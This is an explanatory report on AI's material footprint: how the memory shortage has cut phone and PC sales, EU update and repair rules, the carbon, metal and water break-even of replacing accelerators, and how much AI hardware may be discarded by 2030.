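The shortage has affected cheap phones most because memory makes up more of their cost. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Fall 7.4% in Q2 2026* (2026) put the rise in memory costs at nearly 300% in a year, and memory's share of the cost of parts in low-end phones at over 65%. If the other parts cost the same as before, memory used to be about a third of the total, and the parts for a cheap phone now cost nearly twice as much. In an expensive phone, where memory was 10 to 15% of the cost, the same rise would add 30 to 45%. Apple and Samsung have limited this smaller increase by securing supplies long in advance.

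A manufacturer with a thin profit margin cannot absorb a doubling of its costs, and customers with $100 to spend cannot pay $200. Manufacturers shipped 173 million phones priced below $100 in 2025, and shipments of these phones fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026. In December, IDC forecast that shipments of phones priced below $200 would fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

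Over the same three months, Apple's shipments rose 14.9% and Samsung's 8.1%, while Xiaomi's fell 26.4%. In May, IDC forecast that shipments would fall 23% in the Middle East and Africa but only 6.3% in North America, where most buyers choose expensive models and can often pay in instalments.

Some people also replaced their phones sooner because of the shortage. IDC attributes Apple's record second quarter partly to customers who feared that prices would rise. These purchases are also an effect of AI, even if the buyers had no interest in AI features.

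PC shipments fell similarly a little later. In November 2025 IDC expected them to fall 2.4% in 2026. By March Ubrani and Reith (2026) expected a fall of 11.3%, though they also expected higher prices to increase the market's value by 1.6%. The December forecast is that shipments will fall 13.9% in 2026, to 255 million, and another 11.2% in 2027, to 227 million, the fewest since 2005. In the third quarter of 2026 shipments fell 20.1%, to 62.7 million (IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026)).

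By contributing to the memory shortage, AI in data centres has also made it harder to sell people new hardware for running AI at home. A Copilot+ PC needs 16 GB of memory, and larger models need more, just when memory has become expensive. IDC warned in 2025 that this could derail the industry's plans for AI PCs. Microsoft's 8 GB Surface computers fit that prediction. So does its more recent message, reported in Windows Central's *Think your 8GB Windows PC is too weak for AI?*, that such machines also have a role in AI.

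Samsung's finance chief said in summer 2026 that the memory chip shortage would probably deepen in 2027 and that supplies would stay tight through 2028, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Keeps Consumer Prices High in 'RAMaggedon' Chip Crunch* (2026). IDC expects some improvement in the second half of 2028, but it expects much of the new capacity to go to AI and servers first.

### Fewer sales and longer use

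People are probably keeping their devices longer. Francisco Jeronimo, who leads IDC's research on devices, wrote in October 2026 that "many buyers are keeping their current devices longer", but he did not say how many buyers or how much longer.

A simple calculation shows what the sales figures could mean. If the number of phones in use stays constant, their average life is

average life = phones in use ÷ phones sold per year

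If 5 billion phones are in use, sales of 1.27 billion a year imply that a phone lasts 3.9 years, and sales of 953 million imply 5.2 years. The 5.2-year figure applies only if sales stay that low for years. Sales in 2026 are about 180 million lower than in 2025. If every missing sale is a replacement that somebody has put off, fewer than 4% of owners have delayed replacing their phones.

Sales can also fall without people postponing replacements. Some people who would have bought their first smartphone may go without one, which reduces the number of phones in use but doesn't make any phone last longer. This is most likely in poorer countries, where cheap phones are disappearing. Others may buy a used phone. IDC counts only new phones, so its figures don't distinguish between someone who switches from new to refurbished and someone who buys nothing. The person who switches doesn't keep their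 old phone any longer, but the refurbished phone stays in use longer.

Shipments also measure what manufacturers send to distributors and shops, not what customers buy. PC shipments fell only 3.8% in the second quarter of 2026 and then 20.1% in the third, but households did not change their habits that abruptly. IDC explains that sellers had stocked up early in the year to get ahead of price rises, then sold that stock in the third quarter. For phones, Semiconductor Today reports that distributors and shops are instead reluctant to restock because each phone ties up more money.

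Finally, a shortage of memory may leave some customers unable to buy the new phone they want. Cristiano Amon, the chief executive of the phone-chip maker Qualcomm, said in February 2026 that the availability of memory, and not only its price, would determine the size of the phone market (China Daily (2026)). These customers keep their old phones longer, but they may replace them as soon as supplies recover. In that case, one generation of phones would last a year or two longer, with no lasting change in how often people replace them.

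Keeping phones longer reduces their environmental impact, since much of it comes from manufacturing. But the memory that would have gone into the phones that weren't made has gone into servers. Total production of memory chips is still rising, so the shortage has shifted the environmental impact of making memory from phones to servers without eliminating it.

### Update and repair rules in the European Union

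Governments can also lengthen the life of devices, and the European Union has gone further than most. Its ecodesign rules for phones and tablets took effect on 20 June 2025. Batteries must keep at least 80% of their capacity after 800 charging cycles, and manufacturers must supply certain spare parts for seven years after they stop selling a phone. The rules also cover operating-system updates for at least five years after a manufacturer puts the last unit of a model on the market. Because the five years start when sales end, the rule protects people who buy a model late, unlike Nvidia's support for its chips.

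Manufacturers must make updates available free of charge for those five years *if* they provide them. The European Commission presents this wording as a guarantee of five years of updates, but a manufacturer could read it as a duty not to charge for updates that it chooses to write.

The EU's repair directive, which member states had to apply from 31 July 2026, requires manufacturers to repair certain products for a reasonable price after the legal guarantee expires. They may not use software or hardware to obstruct repairs without a legitimate reason. The directive also adds a year to the guarantee when a customer chooses repair over replacement. The products covered include phones, tablets and servers but, as adopted, not laptops.

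Neither law does much about AI features. An update can bring a new feature to an old phone only if the phone has the hardware for it, and nothing obliges Apple to make its models small enough for an iPhone 15. Repair does not help, because it restores a phone to its original condition, and owners cannot add the memory that the iPhone 15 lacks. Neither law requires a company to keep a remote AI model running.

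Under a 2019 EU directive on the sale of goods, if a product depends on a continuous digital service, the seller is liable for faults in that service for at least two years. A European buyer of something like the Humane AI Pin would probably have had a claim against the shop when the service shut down after eleven months. The buyer would have received a refund, but the device would still have gone to waste.

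These laws also make the evidence harder to interpret. If Europeans keep phones longer in 2027 than in 2024, the reasons could include better batteries, cheaper repairs and longer support as well as high prices.

### Data that would isolate AI's effect

Apple accidentally created something close to an experiment. It released the iPhone 15 and iPhone 15 Pro on the same day in September 2023, but a year later only the Pro received Apple Intelligence. If the feature makes people replace their phones early, owners of the standard model should have replaced theirs sooner than they otherwise would have.

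A direct comparison would not be enough, because people who buy the Pro differ from people who buy the standard model. The previous pair, the iPhone 14 and 14 Pro, can correct for this, since neither runs Apple Intelligence. If *h* is the share of owners who replaced a given model during 2025, then

effect of AI = (h₁₅ − h₁₅ Pro) − (h₁₄ − h₁₄ Pro)

Suppose that in 2025, 18% of iPhone 15 owners and 14% of 15 Pro owners replaced their phones, compared with 25% of iPhone 14 owners and 23% of 14 Pro owners. The gap between standard and Pro owners would be four percentage points for the iPhone 15 models and two for the iPhone 14 models, so AI would have caused two in every 100 iPhone 15 owners to replace their phones that year. This assumes that without AI, the gap would have been the same for both generations. The method would overstate the effect if Pro owners are keener on AI, because more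 iPhone 14 Pro owners would then have upgraded to get it. Using data from 2025 avoids most of the price rises of 2026.

Apple could make this comparison from its own records, and mobile operators could approximate it, because every phone sends a unique number when it connects to a network. Apple Intelligence reached iPhones in the European Union on 31 March 2025, about five months after the United States, so any rise in replacements that it caused should have started later in Europe.

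For PCs, the comparison should include only computers that can run Windows 11, which removes the effect of the Windows 10 deadline. Researchers could take laptops bought in the same month of 2024 at similar prices, some with a Copilot+ processor and some without, and record how many of each kind their owners had replaced by 2027.

The network records could also show how the memory shortage has affected the life of phones. A phone keeps the same device number when it passes from a parent to a child, or from a shop to a second owner, so the date it last connects is a better measure of its life than the date its first owner replaced it. If phones from 2021 are dropping off the networks more slowly in 2026 than phones from 2019 did at the same age in 2024, people are using them for longer. Comparing countries with many cheap phones to countries with few would then help to separate the effect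 of the shortage from the existing trend towards longer use.

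## When replacing working hardware saves resources

Replacing a working accelerator with a more efficient one can save more carbon within months than was emitted in making the new chip, if the chip is heavily used and its electricity comes from fossil fuels. With very clean electricity, the savings may not exceed those emissions within the new chip's lifetime. Early replacement almost always increases the total use of metals, and apparently of water.

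### What it takes to make an accelerator

Little good data on the manufacture of accelerators existed before 2024. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates manufacturing emissions of 208 to 585 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e) per chip for several generations of Google's TPUs. Nvidia's figure for a board with eight H100s is 1,312 kg, or 164 kg for each chip and its share of the board. *Towards Green AI* (2024) estimates about 200 kg for an H100. Google's higher figures don't necessarily mean that making its chips emits more, because the studies don't all count the same surrounding equipment.

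Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, estimated the emissions from making 174 Nvidia workstation and data-centre cards released between 2013 and 2024. Their model is simple enough to write in one line:

kg CO2e per card = 2.0 × area of the GPU chip in cm² + 1.8 × gigabytes of memory + 33

The constant covers the circuit board, casing, heat sink and upstream transport. On this model, emissions per card rose from about 50 kg to about 200 kg over the period, mainly because newer cards have more memory. For the H100, the result is higher than Nvidia's, and the two divide the emissions differently:

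| Part of an H100 | Nvidia | Morand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 68 kg | 176 kg |
| GPU chip | 42 kg | 16 kg |
| Everything else | 53 kg | 33 kg |
| Total | 164 kg | 225 kg |

The model uses the same silicon area per gigabyte of memory for every year, although manufacturers have been fitting more memory into each square centimetre. It therefore probably overstates the growth in emissions from memory. It also uses data from an older manufacturing process for the GPU chip, so it understates the chip's emissions in recent cards. Even with Nvidia's lower total, an H100 causes about three times the emissions of a typical card from 2013.

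For the A100, the model gives 123 kg, close to the 126 kg in a life-cycle assessment for ADEME, the French environment agency. Morand and colleagues took their values for memory and for the rest of the card from the same assessment, so this match confirms the model less than a match with an independent estimate would.

Making the AI cards that Nvidia sold in the year to September 2024 emitted an estimated 698,000 tonnes of CO2e (range 430,000 to 1,074,000). Morand and colleagues describe this as small compared with the total for the whole computing sector, but point out that the cards add to the sector's equipment rather than replacing other devices.

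Life-cycle assessments measure metal depletion by weighting each metal by its scarcity and expressing the total as an equivalent amount of antimony. An A100 comes to about 6 grams on this scale. In a cradle-to-grave study of the A100 by Sophia Falk and colleagues, nearly all of this depletion came from the heat sink and the circuit board, while the GPU and its memory caused most of the manufacturing carbon. Using less metal in the cooler would therefore save more scarce resources than making the chip smaller. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), which assesses the hardware used to develop the speech model Moshi, finds that the power supplies of the surrounding servers also contribute to metal depletion.

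Many of these metals are also toxic or carcinogenic, which endangers people and ecosystems near mines and refineries. *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* cites Falk and colleagues, who studied the A100's materials in detail, for this point. Carbon and antimony figures don't include these dangers. Water is the least certain category, since Morand and colleagues found no recent open data of good quality on water use or toxicity for computing equipment.

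Running an accelerator usually causes more emissions than making it. Schneider and colleagues attribute about 70 to 90% of a TPU's emissions over six years to its operation. A blog post for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, contrasts this with a 2021 paper that used company reports and found that most of cloud companies' emissions came from construction, infrastructure and manufacturing. Differences in how clean the electricity is could alone produce such a reversal. If operation accounts for 80% of a chip's emissions, switching to electricity with a tenth of the emissions lowers that share to 29%.

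### The break-even time

Replacement starts to save carbon once the new device has avoided as much as its manufacture emitted:

break-even time in years = embodied carbon of the new device ÷ (electricity saved per year × carbon intensity)

Carbon intensity is the CO2e emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. The formula omits the old device's embodied carbon because those emissions have already occurred.

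Suppose an old card draws 240 watts on average, or about 2,100 kilowatt-hours a year. Making a new card emits 150 kg of CO2e, but it does the same work with half the electricity, saving 1,050 kilowatt-hours a year. On a grid that burns a lot of coal or gas, with typical emissions of 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, the new card avoids 420 kg a year and offsets its manufacturing emissions in about four months. On a grid with mostly hydroelectric or nuclear power, where 0.03 kg is typical, it avoids only 32 kg a year and takes almost five years to do so. An owner on the second grid who expects to replace the new card after three years would therefore emit less by keeping the old one.

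The result also depends on the amount of work. If the workload grows by half after the upgrade, the saving is halved and the break-even time at 0.4 kg rises to about nine months. If the workload doubles, the new card uses as much electricity as the old one did and never breaks even. These figures assume that the extra work would not have happened without the upgrade. If the owner would otherwise have run it on a second old card they already had, the new card saves 2,100 kilowatt-hours a year and breaks even in two months. A data centre that always uses all its available power, as in the earlier 10-megawatt example, saves no electricity on site.

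Published estimates vary about as widely as the formula suggests. *Toward Sustainable HPC* (2023) examines upgrades between three generations of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (the P100, V100 and A100), using electricity of high, medium and low carbon intensity. Nearly all the upgrades eventually reduce total emissions, but how soon depends heavily on the source of the electricity. For database servers, *TCO2* (Baeuerle, Bodner et al., 2025) finds that a replacement can take from months to tens of years to reduce total emissions.

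*CEO-DC* (2025) makes a stronger case for replacement. It estimates that on grids with medium or high carbon intensity, replacing computing platforms more than four years old could cut their projected emissions by at least 75%. A cut that large requires the new platforms to do the same work with at most a quarter of the electricity. Only some generations of AI hardware have improved by that much.

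Phones and laptops use so little electricity that upgrading them saves little. The table compares three devices using illustrative figures, at 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour. The 200 kg for making the laptop is consistent with Morand and colleagues' remark that making a recent workstation card has about as much impact as making a whole laptop.

| | Phone | Laptop | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied carbon | 60 kg | 200 kg | 150 kg |
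| Electricity per year | 5 kWh | 30 kWh | 2,100 kWh |
| Years of use | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Embodied share of total | 88% | 77% | 3% |
| Break-even if a new one halves the electricity | 60 years | 33 years | 4 months |

Greater efficiency cannot justify replacing the phone early, because even a phone that used no electricity would take 30 years to offset its embodied emissions. For the accelerator, the embodied share of emissions rises from 3% to 32% if the electricity's carbon intensity is 0.03 kg per kWh instead of 0.4 kg.

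Replacing a working device of any kind almost never saves enough metal to make up for the metal in the new one. The break-even formula still applies if one replaces carbon with antimony equivalent, but the electricity saved then counts for almost nothing, because running a chip depletes hardly any metal. Power stations and cables contain metal, but the amount per kilowatt-hour is so small that researchers usually ignore it. A more efficient chip can save metal only if the operator buys fewer chips as a result. If an operator needs more capacity and buys one new accelerator instead of four of an older type, it saves the metal in the other three. If it instead retires four accelerators it already has, the metal in them has already been used, and the new accelerator requires more.

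### One laboratory server in three countries

The most detailed test of these trade-offs for AI hardware appeared in November 2026. López-Rauhut and colleagues studied a small server of the kind a university laboratory might own. They repeatedly trained one vision transformer, a model that learns to classify photographs, and measured the server's electricity use with a wattmeter. They tested eight Nvidia cards from five generations, released between 2015 and 2023.

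Cards from the Turing generation, released in 2018 and 2019, processed about five times as many images per joule as those from the Pascal generation before it. The next generation, Ampere, roughly doubled that figure, but the newest card, from the Ada Lovelace generation, improved little on Ampere. Much of the gain came from software that only the newer cards could run efficiently. One such technique, mixed precision, does part of the calculation with less precise numbers. Together with two other software optimisations, it made an Ampere card about four times as efficient.

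They then calculated the emissions that different choices would have produced from January 2021 to the end of 2026. The server starts with an RTX 2080 Ti card, bought in 2019. The laboratory either keeps this card, replaces it with an RTX A6000 in 2021, or makes that replacement and then buys an RTX 5000 Ada in 2024. In another version, the laboratory buys a whole new server with each new card. Unless stated otherwise, the laboratory keeps its software up to date, switches the server off when it is idle and processes a constant number of images a day, enough to keep the original card busy 90% of the time at the start. The table gives total emissions over six years in kg CO2e, with the change from keeping the old card in brackets.

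| Choice | Poland | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old card | 6,480 | 3,872 | 1,161 |
| Upgrade the card once | 5,286 (−18%) | 3,373 (−13%) | 1,370 (+18%) |
| Upgrade the card twice | 5,284 (−18%) | 3,482 (−10%) | 1,589 (+37%) |
| Replace the whole server twice | 7,644 (+18%) | 5,842 (+51%) | 3,949 (+240%) |
| Keep the old card and old software | 9,066 (+40%) | 5,232 (+35%) | 1,241 (+7%) |
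| Keep the old card and never switch off | 7,658 (+18%) | 4,490 (+16%) | 1,197 (+3%) |
| Upgrade twice and use all the new capacity | 14,172 (+119%) | 8,149 (+110%) | 1,863 (+60%) |

The first upgrade saves carbon in Poland and Germany but not in Sweden, where the electricity is so clean that the card's manufacture outweighs everything it saves. Dividing the 253 kg of embodied carbon in the A6000 by the average yearly saving gives the approximate break-even time:

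| How busy the old card was at the start | Poland | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 1 year | 2 years | 35 years |
| 30% of the time | 3 years | 6 years | over 100 years |

A card that does a third as much work takes three times as long to offset the impact of its manufacture. Upgrading the lightly used server in Germany therefore produces no net saving within six years.

The second upgrade is less worthwhile everywhere because the 2024 card is only slightly more efficient than the one it replaces. In Germany, it saves about 118 kg of operational emissions on the busy server but adds 227 kg of embodied carbon. This is partly because López-Rauhut and colleagues assume that all the hardware reaches the end of its life in January 2027, so they count all of the card's embodied carbon against about three years of use. If the laboratory kept the card for six years and the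 calculation counted only half of its embodied carbon up to 2027, the upgrade would roughly break even in Germany.

Replacing the whole server is a clear mistake for this workload. Each new server adds about 1,180 kg of embodied carbon, and a newer processor, more memory or a faster disk barely improves training efficiency. Servers with processors from 2014 to 2020 performed about equally well with the same graphics card. An old mechanical disk loaded data slowly, but changing the file format made it almost as fast as a solid-state drive.

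Updating software and turning off idle servers can matter more than new hardware, and neither requires manufacturing anything. In Germany, never updating PyTorch, the software library used for training, adds 1,360 kg on the busy server, while the best hardware choice saves only 499 kg. Leaving a server on all the time when the laboratory needs it only 30% of the time adds a similar amount there, 1,257 kg, because the server draws 80 watts while idle.

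Growth in the workload has the largest effect. In the last row of the emissions table, the laboratory gives each new card enough work to keep it running 90% of the time. Total emissions in Germany are 8,149 kg, compared with 3,482 kg for the same two upgrades with a constant workload, but the laboratory also trains on many more images. The increase in emissions is a rebound effect only if the new cards prompted the extra training, since a growing research group might have needed it anyway.

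López-Rauhut and colleagues also modelled a workload that doubles every three years whether or not the laboratory upgrades. If the old card starts out busy 30% of the time, upgrading once reduces emissions in Germany by 9%, and upgrading twice reduces them by 5%. If it starts out busy 90% of the time, it soon cannot keep up, so the laboratory has to upgrade at least once. A second upgrade then reduces emissions by another 2%.

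The results for metals and water are simpler and less favorable to replacement. Keeping the old card causes metal depletion equivalent to 84 grams of antimony. One upgrade raises this by 10%, two by 19%, and replacing the server twice by 266%. These figures are the same for every country and workload.

For water, the researchers weight each litre by how scarce water is where people use it. On this measure, the embodied water of the hardware is at least a hundred times the operational water in every country, and more than a thousand times in Germany and Poland. On the busy server, the first upgrade adds about 70,000 scarcity-weighted litres in manufacture and saves about 50 at German power stations over six years. At that rate, the upgrade would take more than 8,000 years to break even in Germany, compared with about 1,100 in Sweden.

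The water figures are much less certain than the electricity measurements. The embodied and operational values come from different databases, and the researchers describe their embodied figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. They also leave out cooling, so a data centre that evaporates water to cool its chips could save more by upgrading than they calculate. Even so, the gap is large enough that an early upgrade is unlikely to save water overall. The water is also saved and used in different places, so a saving in Germany doesn't help a region with water shortages where chips are made.

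### How long to keep a chip

A break-even time shows whether a single replacement saves resources. An operator that will keep replacing its chips also needs to know how many years to wait between replacements.

Let E be the embodied carbon of the hardware needed for a constant amount of work, and O the yearly emissions from running it when it is new. Suppose that each year of technical progress would save a further fraction g of O. A chip that stays in service for L years then emits, on average over its life, about g × O × L ÷ 2 more per year than the newest chip would. Adding the manufacture, the part of the yearly burden that depends on L is

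E ÷ L + g × O × L ÷ 2

This is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives the carbon-optimal lifetime:

L = √(2E ÷ (g × O))

Suppose a chip has 400 kg of embodied carbon, in the middle of Google's range, and uses 2,100 kilowatt-hours a year when new, and that progress saves 20% a year. The optimal lifetime is 2.2 years if generating electricity emits 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, and about 5.6 years if it emits 0.06 kg. Because of the square root, emissions per kilowatt-hour have to fall to a quarter to double the optimal lifetime.

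Two studies from the University of Illinois calculated such lifetimes for chips like Google's TPUs by simulating AI workloads over a ten-year period. Xue and Huang (2025), in *ReGate*, found an optimum of four to eight years, depending on the workload. Xue, Chang and Huang (2026), in *Auto-Scaling Heterogeneous Neural Processing Units for Energy and Cost-Efficient LLM Serving*, found an optimum of at least three to six years. If an operator replaced its chips every year, manufacturing would cause 70 to 99% of the emissions. The two studies share two researchers and use Google's embodied-carbon data, so they don't confirm each other independently.

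Both results depend on the emissions from generating electricity. Xue and Huang assume 0.0624 kg per kilowatt-hour, which is far cleaner than most grids. *Sustainable Processing-in-DRAM Integration and Replacement for Transformer Inference Servers* (Thapa Magar and Thakkar, 2026) gives an average of 0.269 kg for the part of the United States that includes Virginia, the state with the most data centres. By the formula above, emissions 4.3 times as high would roughly halve the optimal lifetimes, from four to eight years down to about two to four. Two companies with identical chips can therefore calculate different optimal lifetimes if one counts its electricity as clean because it has bought renewable power elsewhere and the other uses the average of its local grid.

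Both Illinois studies, however, also make an assumption that favours early replacement. They let efficiency improve every year by as much as it did between the TPU v4 and the TPU v5p, which Google released at least two years apart. If progress is slower than that, new chips save less and it makes sense to keep old ones longer. The range of three to eight years includes the six or seven years for which Titan and Summit ran, but on a grid with a lot of coal or gas, a chip of that age could be well past the point at which replacing it would minimise carbon emissions.

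Utilisation matters as much as the source of the electricity, because replacing a chip that does less work saves less electricity. Xue and Huang assume that chips are busy 60% of the time and estimate that they use 17 to 32% of their energy while waiting for work. They propose hardware that switches off unused parts of a chip. This would reduce operational emissions by 31 to 63% and lengthen the optimal lifetime to five to nine years, because replacing an old chip saves less if it wastes less electricity.

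Hans, Zhao and Lee (2026), in *CarbonSim*, reached a conclusion more favourable to old machines. Their simulator combines manufacturing emissions with the electricity a machine needs for a given task. They tested five ordinary computers made between 2009 and 2022 on tasks such as multiplying matrices and finding prime numbers. The 2009 computer used much more energy than the others, but machines from 2013 and 2014 used about as much as those from 2020 and 2022 on the matrix task. When lightly loaded, the 2020 machine used less energy than the 2022 one. Because the new machines saved so little electricity, their total emissions were often as high as those of the old ones.

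As expected, old machines did best in Quebec, where electricity emissions were 0.042 kg per kilowatt-hour, and new ones did best in Queensland, where they were 0.579 kg. In another simulation, a group of ten machines of mixed ages emitted less than ten new ones, but took twice as long to finish the work under some scheduling methods.

These results are a better guide to office computers and lightly used servers than to clusters of AI accelerators such as H100s. Efficiency has improved much faster from one generation of AI chips to the next than between the processors that Hans and colleagues tested, and AI companies use their chips more heavily. The measurements are also not fully comparable, because the researchers used the chips' own sensors for the newer computers but a wall meter for the oldest, which also records the power that the disk, fans and power supply use.

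Thapa Magar and Thakkar assume that operators never replace GPUs over a ten-year period, saying that a GPU's embodied carbon far outweighs what a newer one would save. That cannot be true in general, because on Virginia's electricity the card in the earlier example would break even in about six months. They study memory modules that do part of the calculation and account for at most about 2.5% of a server's embodied carbon. Because that share is so small, replacing the modules frequently can make sense even when replacing the server would not. The best interval varies widely with the module and the workload.

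### Carbon that has already been emitted

Some studies disagree because they treat past emissions differently. Many analysts spread a machine's embodied carbon, the emissions from manufacturing it, evenly over its expected life. Retiring a server before the end of that period then appears to save the remaining years' share, although that carbon has already been emitted.

The method used to divide a server's manufacturing emissions over its life can reverse the recommendation on whether to replace it. *Advancing Environmental Sustainability in Data Centers via Carbon Depreciation Models* (2024) compares a four-year-old server with V100 GPUs to a new one with A10G GPUs, both running an image-recognition model and both with an expected life of six years. Spreading the emissions evenly favours the new server. Three other methods, which assign more of the emissions to a server's early years, favour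 the old one.

An invented example shows why. Two servers each took 600 kg of CO2e to make and have an expected life of six years. The old one, in its fourth year, emits 200 kg a year in operation, and the new one would emit 150 kg. The front-loaded method here halves the charge each year:

| Method | Old server this year | New server this year | Apparent choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 200 + 100 = 300 kg | 150 + 100 = 250 kg | Replace |
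| Front-loaded | 200 + 38 = 238 kg | 150 + 305 = 455 kg | Keep |
| Break-even time | Saves nothing | Adds 600 kg, saves 50 kg a year | Keep, since break-even takes 12 years |

Spreading the carbon evenly gives the wrong answer here because it charges the old server for an unavoidable 100 kg. Front-loading gives the right answer here but can fail in other cases. If the old server emitted 600 kg a year and the new one 350 kg, the new one would break even after 2.4 years. Front-loading would still favour the old server, at 638 kg against 655 kg, because it covers only a single year, in which the new server carries about half of its lifetime charge. CarbonSim offers both methods, and front-loading makes its newest machines look worse.

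The expected life of an old chip raises the same problem. *GreenLLM* (2024) describes a system that splits the work of answering queries between old and new GPUs. The calculated carbon saving grows when the assumed life of the old GPUs rises from five years to ten, because the emissions from making them are spread over more years. But assuming a longer life does not itself change emissions. Using an old GPU for longer reduces total emissions only if the owner can then buy fewer new ones, or buy them later, and if this saves more emissions than the extra electricity adds.

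Google's measure of carbon per calculation includes emissions from manufacture, transport and data-centre construction as well as from electricity. Google Cloud says the measure has kept improving up to Ironwood, its seventh generation of TPU. This measure helps a buyer choosing between two new chips, but an operator that already owns the older one should leave out the emissions from making it and compare only those from its future electricity use with the new chip's total emissions.

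## How much AI hardware is discarded and what becomes of it

No large operator publishes how much AI hardware it discards each year, so the totals in news reports are projections. The best-known projections for 2030 differ a hundredfold, from 131,000 to 13.1 million tonnes a year, mainly because they cover different equipment and are based on different estimates of how long it lasts.

### The 2024 projection

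The best-known estimate of electronic waste (e-waste) from generative AI comes from a study led by Peng Wang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published in *Nature Computational Science* in October 2024. Wang and his colleagues projected a total of 1.2 to 5.0 million tonnes between 2020 and 2030, most of it at the end of the period. According to the academy's *Generative AI is creating looming e-waste challenges* (2024), the yearly amount would rise from 2,600 tonnes in 2023 to between 0.4 and 2.5 million tonnes in 2030.

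The model starts with the computing that large language models will need for training and use, and converts it into a number of servers and a mass of equipment, which becomes waste when the servers reach the end of their lives. *Garbage Out*, a summary of the study, says the servers are assumed to last three years and describes four scenarios. In the lowest, hardware manufacturing grows by 41% a year. In the others, demand for computing grows by 85%, 115% or 136% a year. The trade publication Resource Recycling reports that the study counted only servers and their parts, such as processors, memory, storage and power systems.

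Wang and colleagues called their results "initial gross estimates", not a precise forecast (GovTech's *How much e-waste is GenAI expected to create by 2030?*). Shaolei Ren, who studies the environmental effects of computing at the University of California, Riverside, judged that the best public data supported their conclusions (Science Media Centre Spain's *Generative AI expansion could create up to five million tonnes of e-waste*).

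Chip sales now make the top of the range look very unlikely. If servers last three years, those discarded in 2030 will have been bought in 2027. At 16 kg of server per accelerator, as in a 130 kg machine that holds eight, 2.5 million tonnes of waste would contain about 150 million accelerators. The research firm TechInsights estimated that Nvidia shipped about 3.76 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, up from about 2.64 million in 2022. Luccioni and colleagues date these shipments to 2024, apparently by mistake. Nvidia's shipments would have to grow about 2.5-fold every year from 2023 to reach 150 million in 2027. The low figure of 0.4 million tonnes is more plausible, since it implies about 25 million accelerators and growth of about 60% a year. Other companies also make accelerators, so the growth needed would be somewhat lower. The sales figures are also estimates, and the ones Morand and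 colleagues consider most reliable, from Epoch AI, begin only in 2022.

Even in the worst scenario, generative AI's five million tonnes would be about 1% of all e-waste over the period, based on figures from the United Nations' Global E-waste Monitor. The Monitor put the world's total at 62 million tonnes in 2022, up 82% since 2010, and projects 82 million in 2030, as *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) reports.

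### Two estimates from 2026

Alex de Vries-Gao, a data scientist at VU Amsterdam, estimates that AI servers will produce 131,000 to 224,800 tonnes of e-waste a year by 2030 (VU Amsterdam's *New estimate of AI e-waste* (2026)). He based the estimate on how many AI chips the industry can make, rather than on a forecast of demand for computing. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC packages nearly all the leading chips, and its packaging capacity limits the supply.

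Resource Recycling (2026) gives two other reasons why De Vries-Gao's estimate is lower. He assumes that AI servers last four to six years, and he criticises Wang and colleagues for treating every server that runs some AI as dedicated AI hardware. The 90% cut in projected waste in the article's headline applies only to the upper ends of the two ranges. The lower end falls by about two thirds, from 400,000 tonnes to 131,000.

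His figure for 2030 depends little on future sales. Servers discarded in 2030 after four to six years of use entered service between 2024 and 2026, so manufacturers have already made nearly all of them. The main uncertainties are how long those servers will last and how much they weigh.

The Basel Action Network, a group that campaigns against the export of toxic waste, gave a far higher figure in September 2026. Its report *AI E-Waste May be 40 to 60 Times What Has Been Estimated* (2026) projects 8.6 to 13.1 million tonnes a year by 2030. The "40 to 60 times" in the title implies a comparison with about 0.22 million tonnes, which matches De Vries-Gao's upper figure. The new projection is only three to five times Wang and colleagues' upper figure.

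| Projection | What it counts | Tonnes a year by 2030 | Compared with the 82 million tonnes expected worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Servers for generative AI | 0.4 to 2.5 million | 0.5 to 3% |
| De Vries-Gao | AI servers | 0.13 to 0.22 million | 0.2 to 0.3% |
| Basel Action Network | All data-centre equipment, and devices that AI displaces elsewhere | 8.6 to 13.1 million | 10 to 16% |

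The network attributes the difference mainly to scope. It includes the cooling, power, storage and networking equipment that the others leave out, and estimates that servers, accelerators and racks make up only 13% of the mass of a data centre's equipment. But the wider scope can explain at most an eightfold difference, since 100 ÷ 13 is about 7.7, and less if cooling and power equipment lasts longer than servers. The remaining factor of at least five must come from faster growth, shorter equipment lifetimes or equipment outside data centres.

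The projection includes phones, computers and telecommunications equipment that it assumes people will retire early because of AI, an obsolescence effect the network calls "AI Waste Contagion". Phone sales showed little sign of this before 2026, and since then the memory shortage has probably led people to keep devices for longer. The network also bases its projected growth on the industry's stated building plans, including a McKinsey estimate of nearly $7 trillion in spending by 2030, so there will be less to discard if companies build less.

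### How a longer life changes the waste

If every device lasts L years, the waste of a given year equals the mass that manufacturers shipped L years earlier. Suppose they ship 100,000 tonnes of AI hardware in 2024 and 50% more each year. With a three-year life, the waste of 2030 is the hardware of 2027, or 338,000 tonnes. With a six-year life, it is the hardware of 2024, or 100,000 tonnes. The ratio is

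1.5³ ≈ 3.4

and it is larger when growth is faster. If shipped mass grew by 136% a year, the same change in lifetime would reduce the waste of 2030 about 13-fold. The lifetime assumption can therefore account for much of the gap between two projections.

Hardware bought in 2027 still becomes waste in 2033 if it is used for six years. Everything that manufacturers make is eventually discarded, so total waste falls only if they make less. An operator that needs a constant number of accelerators permanently halves its waste by using each one for six years instead of three, because it buys half as many. Keeping old accelerators while buying just as many new ones only postpones the waste.

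The reduction in waste that Wang and colleagues report comes partly from postponing disposal. In their highest scenario, using servers for one more year avoids 62% of the waste, or 3.1 million tonnes. But delaying every disposal by a year would move the 2.5 million tonnes expected in 2030 into 2031, beyond the period they studied, so most of the reduction could be a delay. The extra year would prevent waste if the old servers did work that would otherwise have required buying new ones. Wang and colleagues suggest moving them to less intensive AI or to ordinary computing.

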